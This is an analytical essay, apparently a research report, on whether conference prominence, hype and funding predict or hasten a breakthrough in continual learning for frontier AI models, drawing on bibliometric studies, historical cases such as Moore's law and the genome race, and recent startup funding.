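| Topic | Key research result | Wide use | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks (GANs) | 2014 | Face filters and deepfakes, late 2010s | In ICLR's top 20 from 2018, when the ranking begins, until 2022 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | Joined the top 20 at ICLR 2020 |
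| Meta-learning | 2017 | None under that name | In the top 20 from 2019 to 2022 |
| Diffusion models | 2020 | Image generators, 2022 | Joined the top 20 at ICLR 2023 |
| Scaling of language models | GPT-3, 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | "Large language model" joined the top 20 at ICLR 2023 |
| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | The same month | Papers multiplied in 2025 |

In every row, the research result came before the topic's prominence, as dated by the ranking. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of machine learning papers from 1987 to 2018, describes the same pattern. Methods usually became popular after reaching some milestone, such as beating earlier methods on a benchmark by a large margin.

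Whether language models became prominent before their breakthrough depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) notes that submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in September 2022. Language models were already prominent by then, two months before ChatGPT came out but two years after GPT-3. Counting keywords that autumn would have given a useful sign that a product was coming, but no advance evidence about whether scaling up would work.

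Continual learning still lacks a research result showing a frontier model learning a job over months. The attention it gets today therefore resembles the attention language models got in 2019 more than in 2022, if it resembles either.

### A count of 223 topics

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, filled all four cells with numbers. They collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five conferences: the three above, ACL for language research and CVPR for computer vision. They then looked for signs that a topic was about to surge. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it met four conditions:

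- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

Of the 223 topics with ten or more papers in 2022, 30 "exploded", meaning that their paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times their 2022 count.

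| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The flags caught 19 of the 30 explosions (63%), but only 19 of the 71 flagged topics exploded (27%), so nearly three quarters of the warnings were false. Looking back only at the successes would hide these false warnings. Overall, 13.5% of topics exploded, compared with 7% of those without a flag. Flagged topics were therefore about twice as likely to explode as the average topic.

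Even this modest figure may be too favorable. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the conditions after studying five known surges. One of these, 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing scenes), took off in 2024, within the period they were trying to predict.

The threshold for an explosion is also lower than it sounds, because the conferences themselves grew. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold. A topic could triple by 2025 by raising its share by only about a third. Contrastive learning, one of the false alarms, peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 count, and its share of papers was falling.

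The larger problem is that the study measures whether popular topics attract more papers, not whether the research led to anything useful. Predicting further popularity should be easier than predicting success. "Diffusion model" papers rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, and millions of people used the resulting image generators, but another topic could triple its papers without producing one useful product.

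Continual learning would almost certainly have failed the first condition, because researchers had been publishing on it for too long. But interpretability, or research into what happens inside a model, failed for the same reason and then grew 4.4-fold, so failing is not a bad sign. The method can't detect when an old topic will revive, and people now expect continual learning to revive.

### Bursts, links and review scores

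In 2002, Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, published the standard method for deciding whether attention to a topic has really risen. It assumes that the topic is always in one of two states, normal or bursting, and finds the sequence of states that best fits the yearly counts. It penalizes each switch into the bursting state, so that one slightly busy year isn't classed as a burst.

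Suppose a conference has 2,000 papers a year, and a topic accounts for 1% of them in normal years and 2% in a burst. If k papers in one year are on the topic, the evidence for a burst is

k × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + (2,000 − k) × ln(0.98 / 0.99).

With 40 papers this is 7.8, and with 30 it is 0.8. A common penalty for a ten-year record is ln(10), or 2.3. One year with 40 papers is therefore enough for a burst, but with 30 papers it takes three years in a row. The method uses a topic's share of papers, so a conference that doubles in size doesn't create a burst by itself. The method dates a rise in attention well but doesn't measure whether the research worked.

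Entrants in the 2021 Science4Cast competition tried to predict research directions in AI. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* describes how the organizers extracted concepts from 143,000 AI papers and linked any two that appeared together in a title or abstract. The resulting network had 64,719 concepts (Valente, 2022, *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*). Entrants saw the network as it stood in 2017 and estimated which unlinked pairs would be linked by 2020. Lu won by blending a neural network with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees (Lu, 2022, *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence*). *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported high accuracy on a similar task in quantum physics.

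Accuracy here measures how well a method ranks pairs, and a method that ranks them well can still produce mostly false alarms. The network has about 2.1 billion possible pairs. Suppose one unlinked pair in 1,000 becomes linked, and a method flags 90% of those pairs and 10% of the others. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Even a correct flag means only that someone wrote about both concepts together. A program might have predicted papers on continual learning in language models without indicating whether the models would learn.

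Expert reviewers' scores also do little to identify important work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) found practically no correlation between the scores of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and a measure of how far each paper redirected later research. Accepted papers did no better on the measure than rejected papers posted elsewhere.

Huang also concludes that reviewers overrate fashionable fields, including diffusion models. That conclusion is doubtful. Huang's measure puts a landmark diffusion paper, Score-Based SDE, below about three quarters of the papers it ranks, so it may underrate the field. González-Márquez and Kobak found no systematic differences in review scores between fields. Another of Huang's results is close to circular. Growth after papers that "initiate" a topic is 7.55 times as large as growth after comparable papers, but Huang defines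 an initiator as any paper in a topic whose share then at least doubles.

### Does hype have a predictable shape?

The best-known model of technological attention is the hype cycle, from the research and advisory company Gartner. Expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover as people learn what it is good for. If every technology followed this pattern, a forecaster could treat early disappointment as a stage on the way to success.

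Most technologies don't appear to follow the stages of Gartner's hype cycle. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of technologies moved through the stages as described. Many appeared on one chart and then vanished. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough that follows the initial hype never come out. Gartner places technologies on its charts by judgment, so these tests partly measure how consistent the company has been. Still, they give no reason to expect a second wave of interest to succeed because the first one failed.

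### Continual learning's first wave

Continual learning has already had one wave of research interest. Interest in catastrophic forgetting grew after deep learning took off in 2012, according to Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published a method called elastic weight consolidation, which discourages a network from changing the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Their paper had 1,439 citations by 2021, according to *Scientific X-ray* (2021).

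In the earlier example of a network with two weights, both are 1 after task A, and training on task B alone raises w₁ to 3, which spoils the answer to A. Both weights mattered equally for A, so elastic weight consolidation adds an equal penalty for moving either one, and training minimizes

(w₁ − 3)² + λ[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the result is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network now answers 3 on task A, where the right answer is 2, and 2 on task B, where the right answer is 3. It has forgotten half as much as before but has also learned half as much. The method misses the solution to both tasks, 3 and −1, because it protects each weight separately and never considers that lowering w₂ could make up for raising w₁.

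Other researchers gave each task its own part of the network, or stored old examples and mixed them into later training. The field did well by the usual measures. González-Márquez and Kobak counted 339 ICLR submissions with the keyword "continual learning" from 2017 to 2024, compared with 180 for neural architecture search. The 339 were about 1.4% of all submissions. Continual learning entered ICLR's top 20 topics in 2022 and was still there in 2025. The Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents (CoLLAS) first met in 2022, and ICLR lists continual learning among its 2026 workshop topics.

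None of this produced a frontier model that kept learning after release. Five years after entering the top 20, continual learning still counts as a prominent topic without a widely used advance. A forecaster who accepts notes and skill files as continual learning could count it as a success, but those features came mostly from people building language-model agents and owe little to the methods of the first wave. Meta-learning's goal was reached in a similarly indirect way.

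Because ICLR has grown so much, it is hard to measure the current wave of interest in continual learning by counting papers. The last column of the table below shows how many papers on the topic the conference would have had if their share had stayed at 1.4%.

| ICLR | Papers reviewed | Expected at a constant 1.4% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 972 | 14 |
| 2022 | 3,375 | 47 |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 160 |
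| 2026 | 18,791 | 263 |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 566 |

The number of continual learning papers at ICLR 2027 would have doubled in a year even if researchers' interest in the topic had not changed.

### Did the field work on the wrong problems?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, AI researcher Andrew Lampinen describes how researchers worried that storing old examples would become impractical as tasks multiplied, so they invented many ways to prevent forgetting without stored examples. They mostly tested these methods on small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, with long sequences of tasks. Lampinen thinks much of that work became less important when larger, pretrained models turned out to forget less.

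Lampinen thinks the main unsolved problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models can do something like this within a session, but nobody has a general method for carrying the benefit into later sessions.

The first wave's tests also differed from real work in how they handled changes of task. Bell and colleagues explain that many benchmarks tell the system which task it is facing, or make that information irrelevant. This simplifies academic experiments, but a deployed system has to detect for itself when a customer wants something new.

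This is easier to see now than in 2017, when no one had a large pretrained language model to test. Forgetting also remains an obstacle to updating weights in the smaller models that researchers publish on. Lampinen's criticism is strongest as an explanation of why so many papers had so little practical effect. Researchers made steady progress on benchmarks that turned out not to test the most important difficulties.

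The present wave shows signs of being different. In October 2025, 23 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science seminars. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* that the group wanted benchmarks closer to real use, such as personalization over time, with realistic limits on computing power. The group also recommended combining in-context learning with occasional updates to the weights. In his own talk, Kanan called minimizing forgetting "the wrong goal". He wants researchers to maximize retained ability and help with later tasks per unit of computing power.

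That is much closer to what an employer would want. Researchers can also now start from capable models and use tests that compare a system with and without its past experience, and companies have an obvious reason to use whatever works. Frontier models' improvement on Epoch AI's board game is a better reason for optimism than any number of workshops, because it is direct evidence about learning.

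### How far prominence should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 10% chance of a breakthrough within five years, before she considers its popularity. She believes that 60% of breakthroughs come from topics that were already prominent, and that 20% of topics without a breakthrough were prominent too. All three figures are invented. When she learns that the topic is prominent, her forecast should rise to

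(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

Khanbayov and Kurban flagged 63% of the topics that exploded and 27% of those that didn't. Replacing the invented rates with these gives an answer of 21%. A topic exploding is an imperfect substitute for a breakthrough, but the result suggests that the invented rates are not wildly pessimistic.

She should make this adjustment only once. Continual learning was in ICLR's top 20 every year from 2022 to 2025. If she tripled her odds each time a new list came out, she would go from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 90%, even if no one had made any progress. The lists mostly reflect the same people continuing the same work, so the later ones add very little evidence.

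She also needs to avoid counting a research result twice. If a striking experiment has already raised her forecast, the papers it inspires are not separate evidence. Suppose that after such an experiment, a topic becomes prominent in 90% of the cases that lead to a breakthrough and in 75% of those that don't. Prominence would then raise her forecast from 10% to only 12%.

Conferences may also be getting slower to reflect what AI companies know. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data had 47 papers with the keyword "reasoning" in 2024, all submitted before o1's release, and 216 in 2025. A company that learned how to update a frontier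 model's weights safely would have good commercial reasons to sell the product first and publish later, if at all.

Secrecy weakens the evidence in both directions. If only 40% of breakthroughs now come from topics that are already prominent, and the other figures stay the same, prominence raises a 10% forecast to 18% instead of 25%, and a lack of prominence lowers it to about 8% instead of 5%. A year in which few conference papers covered a topic would therefore be only a weak reason to expect a long wait.

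## Can expectations bring a milestone forward or push it back?

Expectations can bring a milestone forward if they lead people to do work they would not otherwise have done, and if a shortage of that work was holding the milestone back. There is good evidence that expectations attract money and people, but much less about how many years this saves. Some forecasts delay a milestone, either by persuading people to wait or by raising hopes that are then disappointed, so that the field loses its funding.

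### A bank that failed because people expected it to

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, explained the idea with an invented bank. The bank is financially healthy, but a rumor spreads that it cannot repay its depositors. Those who believe the rumor come to withdraw their money, and the growing lines alarm other depositors, who do the same until the bank can no longer pay.

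Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. This happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. Merton warned that the prophet will point to the outcome as proof of having been right all along. He also mentioned the reverse case, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behavior.

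*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets two conditions for calling a belief self-fulfilling. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved misunderstand this, as depositors do if they conclude after a run that the bank was always unsound. The second condition would exclude many technology races, because a company that works on continual learning only to keep up with its rivals may understand how beliefs are driving the race. But anyone forecasting a date only needs to know whether the belief changed the outcome.

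Even bank runs are a weaker example of self-fulfilling expectations than they seem. Biggs reviews studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds clear evidence that runs made sound banks suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail for good. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept their confidence in the solvent ones. A false expectation has less effect when well-informed people with a lot of money can check it.

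### How a promise becomes a budget

In the 1990s, the Dutch researchers Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how expectations work in technology. In *Promising technology* (1993), van Lente argued that people turn promises into requirements.

Suppose a university group shows that a small model can learn a customer's preferences overnight, and promises that a frontier model will do the same by 2029. Journalists and investors repeat the promise. The managers of an AI company don't know whether it is realistic, but they can't tell their board that they have no plan for something their rivals may soon sell. They make "learns from each customer by 2029" a requirement in the product plan, and anyone who wants to drop it has to explain why. The company assigns twenty engineers and a share of its chips to the project. The engineers spend a year on dull problems such as storing and loading thousands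 of customers' weights cheaply, which nobody would have funded without the promise. If the work succeeds, the company announces the result and other companies raise their own targets, which starts the cycle again.

Nobody in this example needed to know that the promise was true. Brown and Michael say in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that expectations matter most before a technology has proved its practical value, when its supporters still need to keep investment going. Weight updating in frontier models is at that stage. But the company might not deliver what it promised, because the twenty engineers could spend their year improving notes and call it continual learning.

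*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a special journal issue on research into expectations about technology. Much of this research consists of case studies of technologies that attracted strong promises. These studies can show in detail how a promise brought in money, but they can't show how much sooner the technology arrived as a result unless they compare it with a similar technology that nobody promoted.

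### How much does extra effort help?

A simple model shows what is missing. Let E be the yearly research effort compared with today's, and let the hazard rate, the chance per year that the milestone arrives if it hasn't yet, be

h = 0.10 × Eᵃ.

The exponent a measures how much extra effort raises the hazard rate. At today's effort, E = 1, the hazard rate is 10% a year and the median wait is ln(2) / 0.10 = 6.9 years. If expectations triple the effort and a is 0.5, the hazard rate rises to 0.10 × √3 = 17.3% a year and the median wait falls to 4.0 years. If a is 0, the median wait stays at 6.9 years even when effort triples.

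| Value of a | Hazard rate after effort triples | Median wait | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.9 years | 39% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 5.6 years | 46% |
| 0.5 | 17.3% | 4.0 years | 58% |
| 1 | 30% | 2.3 years | 78% |

Two of Davidson's ways of counting failed attempts at human-level AI match the extremes of this table. Counting calendar years means setting a to 0, and counting every researcher-year equally means setting it to 1. Two people could therefore agree that hype had tripled the research effort but still disagree by more than four years about the date of the milestone.

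The exponent is probably below 1 for most research because people duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are ten plausible ideas, one of which works, and each team picks one at random. Ten teams will try about 6.5 of the ideas on average, because some will pick the same one. Thirty teams will try about 9.6. Tripling the number of teams raises the chance that someone tries the right idea by only 47%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.35.

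The evidence on real values of the exponent is indirect. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Later doublings were harder, so much of the added effort probably went into keeping up the pace. If all the doublings had been equally difficult, the estimate would mean that the extra effort was nearly useless. We can't calculate the exponent without knowing how fast the difficulty grew.

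Chip design also shows that the type of effort matters. Until the 1980s, a chip with twice as many transistors needed twice as many engineers to design it, according to the blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022). Hiring could not have kept up, but a few engineers removed this limit by writing software that automated much of the design. The post estimates that without this software, progress would have stopped in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per chip.

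For continual learning, the exponent depends on what is delaying the milestone. Adding researchers should help if the field lacks a good idea for updating weights safely, because they can try different ideas, but it will help much less if researchers mainly need to see how a model behaves over six months with real customers.

### Moore's law and the chip roadmap

Moore's law is the strongest candidate for a technology forecast that helped make itself come true. In 1965, Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. In 1975, by then at Intel, he revised this to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* page recounts. The industry kept close to that pace for decades.

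Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, argues that no law of physics made the pace of Moore's Law inevitable. He suggests that through the 1980s it was partly a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Memory-chip makers expected their competitors to release a new generation every three years, so each had to do the same. A company might have made more profit on a different schedule if its competitors had been slower.

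Shared expectations were especially useful here because chipmaking depends on many companies. A new machine for printing circuits is of little use until other suppliers have matching chemicals and measuring equipment, and each supplier has to start work years before it can sell anything. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, says that Moore and his colleagues promoted the law heavily because Intel relied on other companies' materials and equipment to keep up with it. Moore later said the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

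In the 1990s, the industry turned the expectation into a formal plan. About 200 people from companies, universities and the US government met in November 1992 to agree on what chipmakers would need over the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that many organizations used the resulting roadmap to decide what to develop and where to invest. When the planners updated it in 1994, many experts doubted that the pace could continue. But the planners couldn't agree on when or how it would slow, so they assumed Moore's law would hold for another 15 years.

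Chips advanced faster than the roadmap predicted. The 1992 version expected chips with features of 0.18 microns in 2001, but they arrived in 1999 because the interval between generations had shrunk from three years to two. The 1999 version predicted a return to three years, but the next generation again came after two. Companies were therefore not simply following the plan. The roadmap may have sped them up by showing each company what its rivals would have and when, so that each tried to get there first.

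Flamm gives other possible reasons for the faster pace. Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors, and SEMATECH, the American industry's research consortium, had made shorter intervals an explicit goal. He thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a faster schedule that suppliers believed.

By 2016, the chip industry had believed in Moore's law for half a century, but that belief didn't sustain the pace of progress. Progress slowed as transistors became harder and more expensive to shrink, and the international roadmap ended that year, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

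Chipmakers had a clear measure of progress and a method that already worked, making the features on a chip smaller. Continual learning has neither an agreed measure nor a proven method for frontier models. Moore's law is therefore stronger evidence that shared expectations could help after a breakthrough than that they would help anyone make one. Once one company had shown that a frontier model could safely learn from each customer, a shared expectation could help chipmakers, cloud providers and testers prepare for continual learning at the same time.

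### The race to read the human genome

Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010) argue in *Exuberant innovation* that excessive enthusiasm can be useful. In what they call a social bubble, supporters of a project reinforce each other's hopes until they commit far more to it than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Many of them lose money, but society may keep something valuable that cautious investors would never have paid for.

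Their main example is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the complete sequence of human DNA by 2005, at an estimated cost of $3 billion. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would do it in three years for $300 million. Venter's method broke the whole genome into small pieces and used a computer to put them back together. The US National Institutes of Health had earlier refused to fund this method because it doubted the method would work. In September 1998, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the spring of 2001. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

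Gisler and colleagues attribute the early finish mainly to the competition. In September 1998, the public project had about seven years left on its original schedule, and it finished in about four and a half, or roughly 1.5 times as fast. If the race doubled the total effort (an invented figure), then

a = ln(1.5) / ln(2) ≈ 0.6.

This is probably too high for continual learning. By 1998, researchers had already sequenced smaller genomes and knew roughly how to sequence the human one, so more machines and more money sped up the work fairly directly. By contrast, nobody can yet say how many machines it would take to make a frontier model learn a job.

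The financial part of the argument is less convincing. An index of biotechnology shares almost quadrupled between 1998 and March 2000. Internet companies' shares were also soaring, so Gisler and colleagues divided the biotechnology index by the Nasdaq index to isolate the rise specific to biotechnology. The ratio stayed roughly flat until the end of November 1999, then rose sharply for about three months. The public project had moved its deadline more than a year before the ratio rose, so this biotechnology bubble can't have caused the change. But private investors had been funding genome companies since the early 1990s, and by 1993 their spending in the United States roughly matched that of government and nonprofit organizations.

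The Human Genome Project's supporters were too optimistic about medicine. When researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, they were sure a treatment would soon follow. In 2010, Gisler and colleagues still saw little progress in diagnosis and treatment, but the cost of reading DNA had fallen sharply. A similar surge of money for continual learning could pay for better memory systems and cheaper training, even if AI employees arrived later than expected.

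Their wider list of social bubbles includes the British railway boom of the 1840s, the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the internet boom. All three left something behind. To find out whether social bubbles are usually useful, researchers would also have to count those that left nothing, and one of the cases discussed next left almost nothing.

### When high hopes disappoint

Japan's "fifth generation" computer project had high expectations and steady funding, but it did not produce the machines it promised. The government began the ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that would reason logically, translate languages and hold conversations, and spent more than $400 million on it. The researchers built computers that ran many logical deductions at once, but companies had little use for them, and ordinary computers improved faster.

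The Fifth Generation project had more influence abroad. Britain responded in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey program, and the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it expected to cost about $1 billion over a decade. Both governments feared that Japan would succeed. The project is therefore good evidence that a forecast can attract funding, even in other countries, and a clear case in which the funding did not produce the milestone.

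British AI research had been short of money partly because of an earlier disappointment. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised, and the government then cut support to all but a few universities. A second "AI winter" came in the late 1980s. Businesses lost interest in expert systems, which followed hand-written rules, and the market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

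It is unclear whether the broken promises delayed AI by years. Lighthill was complaining about progress that was already slow, so the slow progress that followed might have happened without the cuts. AI also needed some data and hardware from outside the field, which more money for AI researchers in 1975 or 1988 would not have produced. The neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 learned from more than a million labeled photographs and trained on two graphics chips designed for video games.

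The effort model shows what a boom and a bust can do together. Start with the same 10% hazard rate and an exponent of 0.5. Effort triples for two years, then disappointed funders cut it to a third of its original level for three years, and then it returns to normal. The hazard adds up to 2 × 0.173 = 0.346 during the boom and 3 × 0.058 = 0.173 during the bust. The median comes when the total reaches ln(2), or 0.693, so the remaining 0.174 takes another 1.7 years at the normal rate. The median wait is

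2 + 3 + 1.7 = 6.7 years,

compared with 6.9 years at constant effort. The boom and bust together save only about two months, although researchers did 40% more work over the first five years. A slightly longer bust would have made the milestone later.

This calculation omits lasting benefits the boom might produce, such as trained researchers or cheaper chips, which would improve the outcome. It also omits the loss of people who quit the field during the bust and never return. The size of the bust probably depends on how wrong the public forecasts were. A company that promises human-level learning by 2027 but delivers only a better note-taking tool risks more than one that promised only the tool.

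### Crowding and waiting

A surge of interest can also slow new ideas. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans published an analysis of 90 million scientific papers in many fields. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, summarizes their finding that as a field publishes more papers, new ones attract less attention relative to established ones, and accepted ideas become harder to challenge. A likely reason is that readers who can't keep up rely on well-known work.

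Suppose that all the teams in the earlier example choose among the three most fashionable of the ten ideas. Ten teams will almost certainly try all three, and thirty will do little better. The exponent is then close to zero, even if every team does excellent work. If none of the three ideas is the right one, all the extra effort is wasted.

Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. A field might keep citing the same papers because they are right. AI research is a partial counterexample, since the number of papers grew rapidly in the years when models improved fastest. Chu and Evans's result is a reason to expect a low exponent when a field grows by adding people who all read the same papers. Such growth would be less of a problem if the newcomers brought different ideas or worked inside companies that don't publish.

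Other promises cause delay because they are too vague. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two uses of nanotechnology, flexible electronics and drug delivery. Promises about what nanotechnology might do someday were effective in policy debates, but nobody had said what customers would buy, so companies hesitated to invest in any particular product and waited for others to go first.

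In a similar case, the expectation that the government would sequence the human genome helped to stop a company from starting the work. In 1987, the Nobel Prize winner Walter Gilbert tried to start a company that would sequence the genome within a decade for about $300 million, but he couldn't raise the money. Investors had become less enthusiastic about biotechnology, the stock market crashed that October, and the government's well-publicized plans made investors reluctant to back a company whose main product might soon be free.

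Continual learning could produce the same kind of waiting. A software company that expects OpenAI or Anthropic to sell a model that updates its weights next year has little reason to build its own learning system now. If the release keeps slipping, each new forecast of "next year" could lead the company to postpone its own work again. Frontier companies have the opposite incentive, because they can't rely on a rival to sell them its best model. A confident early forecast may therefore speed up work at a few large developers and delay it at many smaller ones.

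### Would it have happened anyway?

A forecast may come true because the forecaster read the evidence well, even if the forecast had no effect on the outcome. Patel and others brought their dates forward in 2026 after AI systems had settled famous mathematical problems. If continual learning arrives by 2030, their optimism and the accompanying investment will seem to have helped, even if the same research would have succeeded without either.

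In schools, students whose teachers expect more of them do better, but mostly because teachers know who has done well before. To isolate the effect of the expectation, experimenters chose students at random and told their teachers that these students had unusual potential. The effect was modest. Biggs reports that, under the best conditions, the chosen students later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on IQ tests, so 63% of them beat the median of the other students, compared with 50% expected by chance.

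A study of music downloads found a similar limit. Researchers let people listen to unfamiliar songs and see how often others had downloaded them. Partway through, they secretly reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. This changed which songs people tried, and downloads of the worst songs rose while downloads of the best ones fell. But quality still mattered, and the very best songs gradually climbed back.

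Researchers can't randomly assign hype to technologies, but an expectation that was false from the start can show how much work hype attracts when there is no progress behind it. In July 2023, a team in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature, which physicists had sought for decades. Laboratories around the world rushed to test it and concluded within weeks that the claim was wrong. The announcement quickly drew a lot of effort, but a room-temperature superconductor is not noticeably closer. A celebrated demonstration of continual learning that later failed to replicate would allow the same kind of test.

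Funding lotteries could help measure what the extra work achieves. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, draw lots between proposals that reviewers rate about equally. Comparing the winners with the losers avoids the bias that arises because funders normally choose the more promising projects. The comparison would still overstate how much funding brings a milestone forward, because another team may soon do the work that an unlucky applicant could not.

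The origin of the method that makes continual learning practical will be the most useful evidence of whether expectations brought it forward. If the method comes from a team that a company set up because of the attention since 2025, and uses an idea that nobody previously had the money to test, that would be strong evidence of a self-fulfilling expectation. But Richard Sutton was working on agents that never stop learning long before that attention began. If his research supplies the method, the recent interest will have contributed little to the discovery, though it may still have brought in the money for the chips and engineers that turn it into a product.

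## Has attention to continual learning moved money and researchers?

Since June 2025, five new companies that want AI to keep learning from experience have announced about $1.4 billion in funding. Almost 80% of it went to one company, Ineffable Intelligence in London. The total is large for a single research topic but very small compared with spending on frontier AI. The attention probably made it easier for founders to raise money, but there is much less evidence that it changed what researchers work on.

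### What followed the 2025 debate

In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and several prominent researchers soon said similar things. In August, Richard Sutton wrote in the summary of a talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), that the AI industry had largely "lost its way" and needed agents that learn continually. In October, Rafael Rafailov of the AI company Thinking Machines told a conference that the first superintelligence "will be a superhuman learner", according to VentureBeat. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the problem on Patel's podcast later that year.

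The funding came in 2026. The table lists six companies whose founders or backers name learning from experience as an aim.

| Company | Announced funding | What it wants to build | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption Labs | $50 million, February 2026 | Models that adapt continuously without expensive retraining | Changes around fixed main weights |
| NeoCognition | $40 million, April 2026 | Agents that become specialists on the job | Agents build a model of the field they work in |
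| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | A "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience | Reinforcement learning |
| Core Automation | $100 million, by May 2026 | Automated research, and models that learn continuously | New architectures and learning algorithms |
| Oak Lab | Not disclosed | An agent that learns and plans in real time | Reinforcement learning without stored data |
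| Noeri | $110 million, November 2026 | Company AIs that keep learning from real work | Mostly better instructions and tools, sometimes new weights |

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, runs Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, calls it the largest seed round in Europe.

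About a year after his talk, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video game programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without saving old data to train on again. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a few light bulbs. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods are too "weak and inefficient" for this and need "fundamentally new ideas".

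Adaption Labs, by contrast, wants to adapt models without changing their main weights. Its co-founder Sara Hooker described two methods in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026). In the first, the system picks from a collection of small trained add-ons to suit the user's question. In the second, it adjusts the model's probability of choosing each possible word to suit the task. Both methods adapt a model to a request, but they amount to continual learning only if the system also improves its add-ons or its choices through use.

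NeoCognition's founder, Yu Su of Ohio State University, argues that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time. According to Creative Collaboration's *NeoCognition’s $40M bet on self-learning AI agents* (2026), he proposes that agents learn how a particular field works while they work in it.

### Which companies belong in the count

The total depends on how companies are labelled. When Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, launched Core Automation, he said he wanted to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. By August, Axios (2026) was calling the company "an AI continual learning model developer". Both descriptions are fair, because Tworek wants to automate research and to build models that learn after release. But a count of continual learning companies would rise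 if journalists and founders used the fashionable term more often for the same work.

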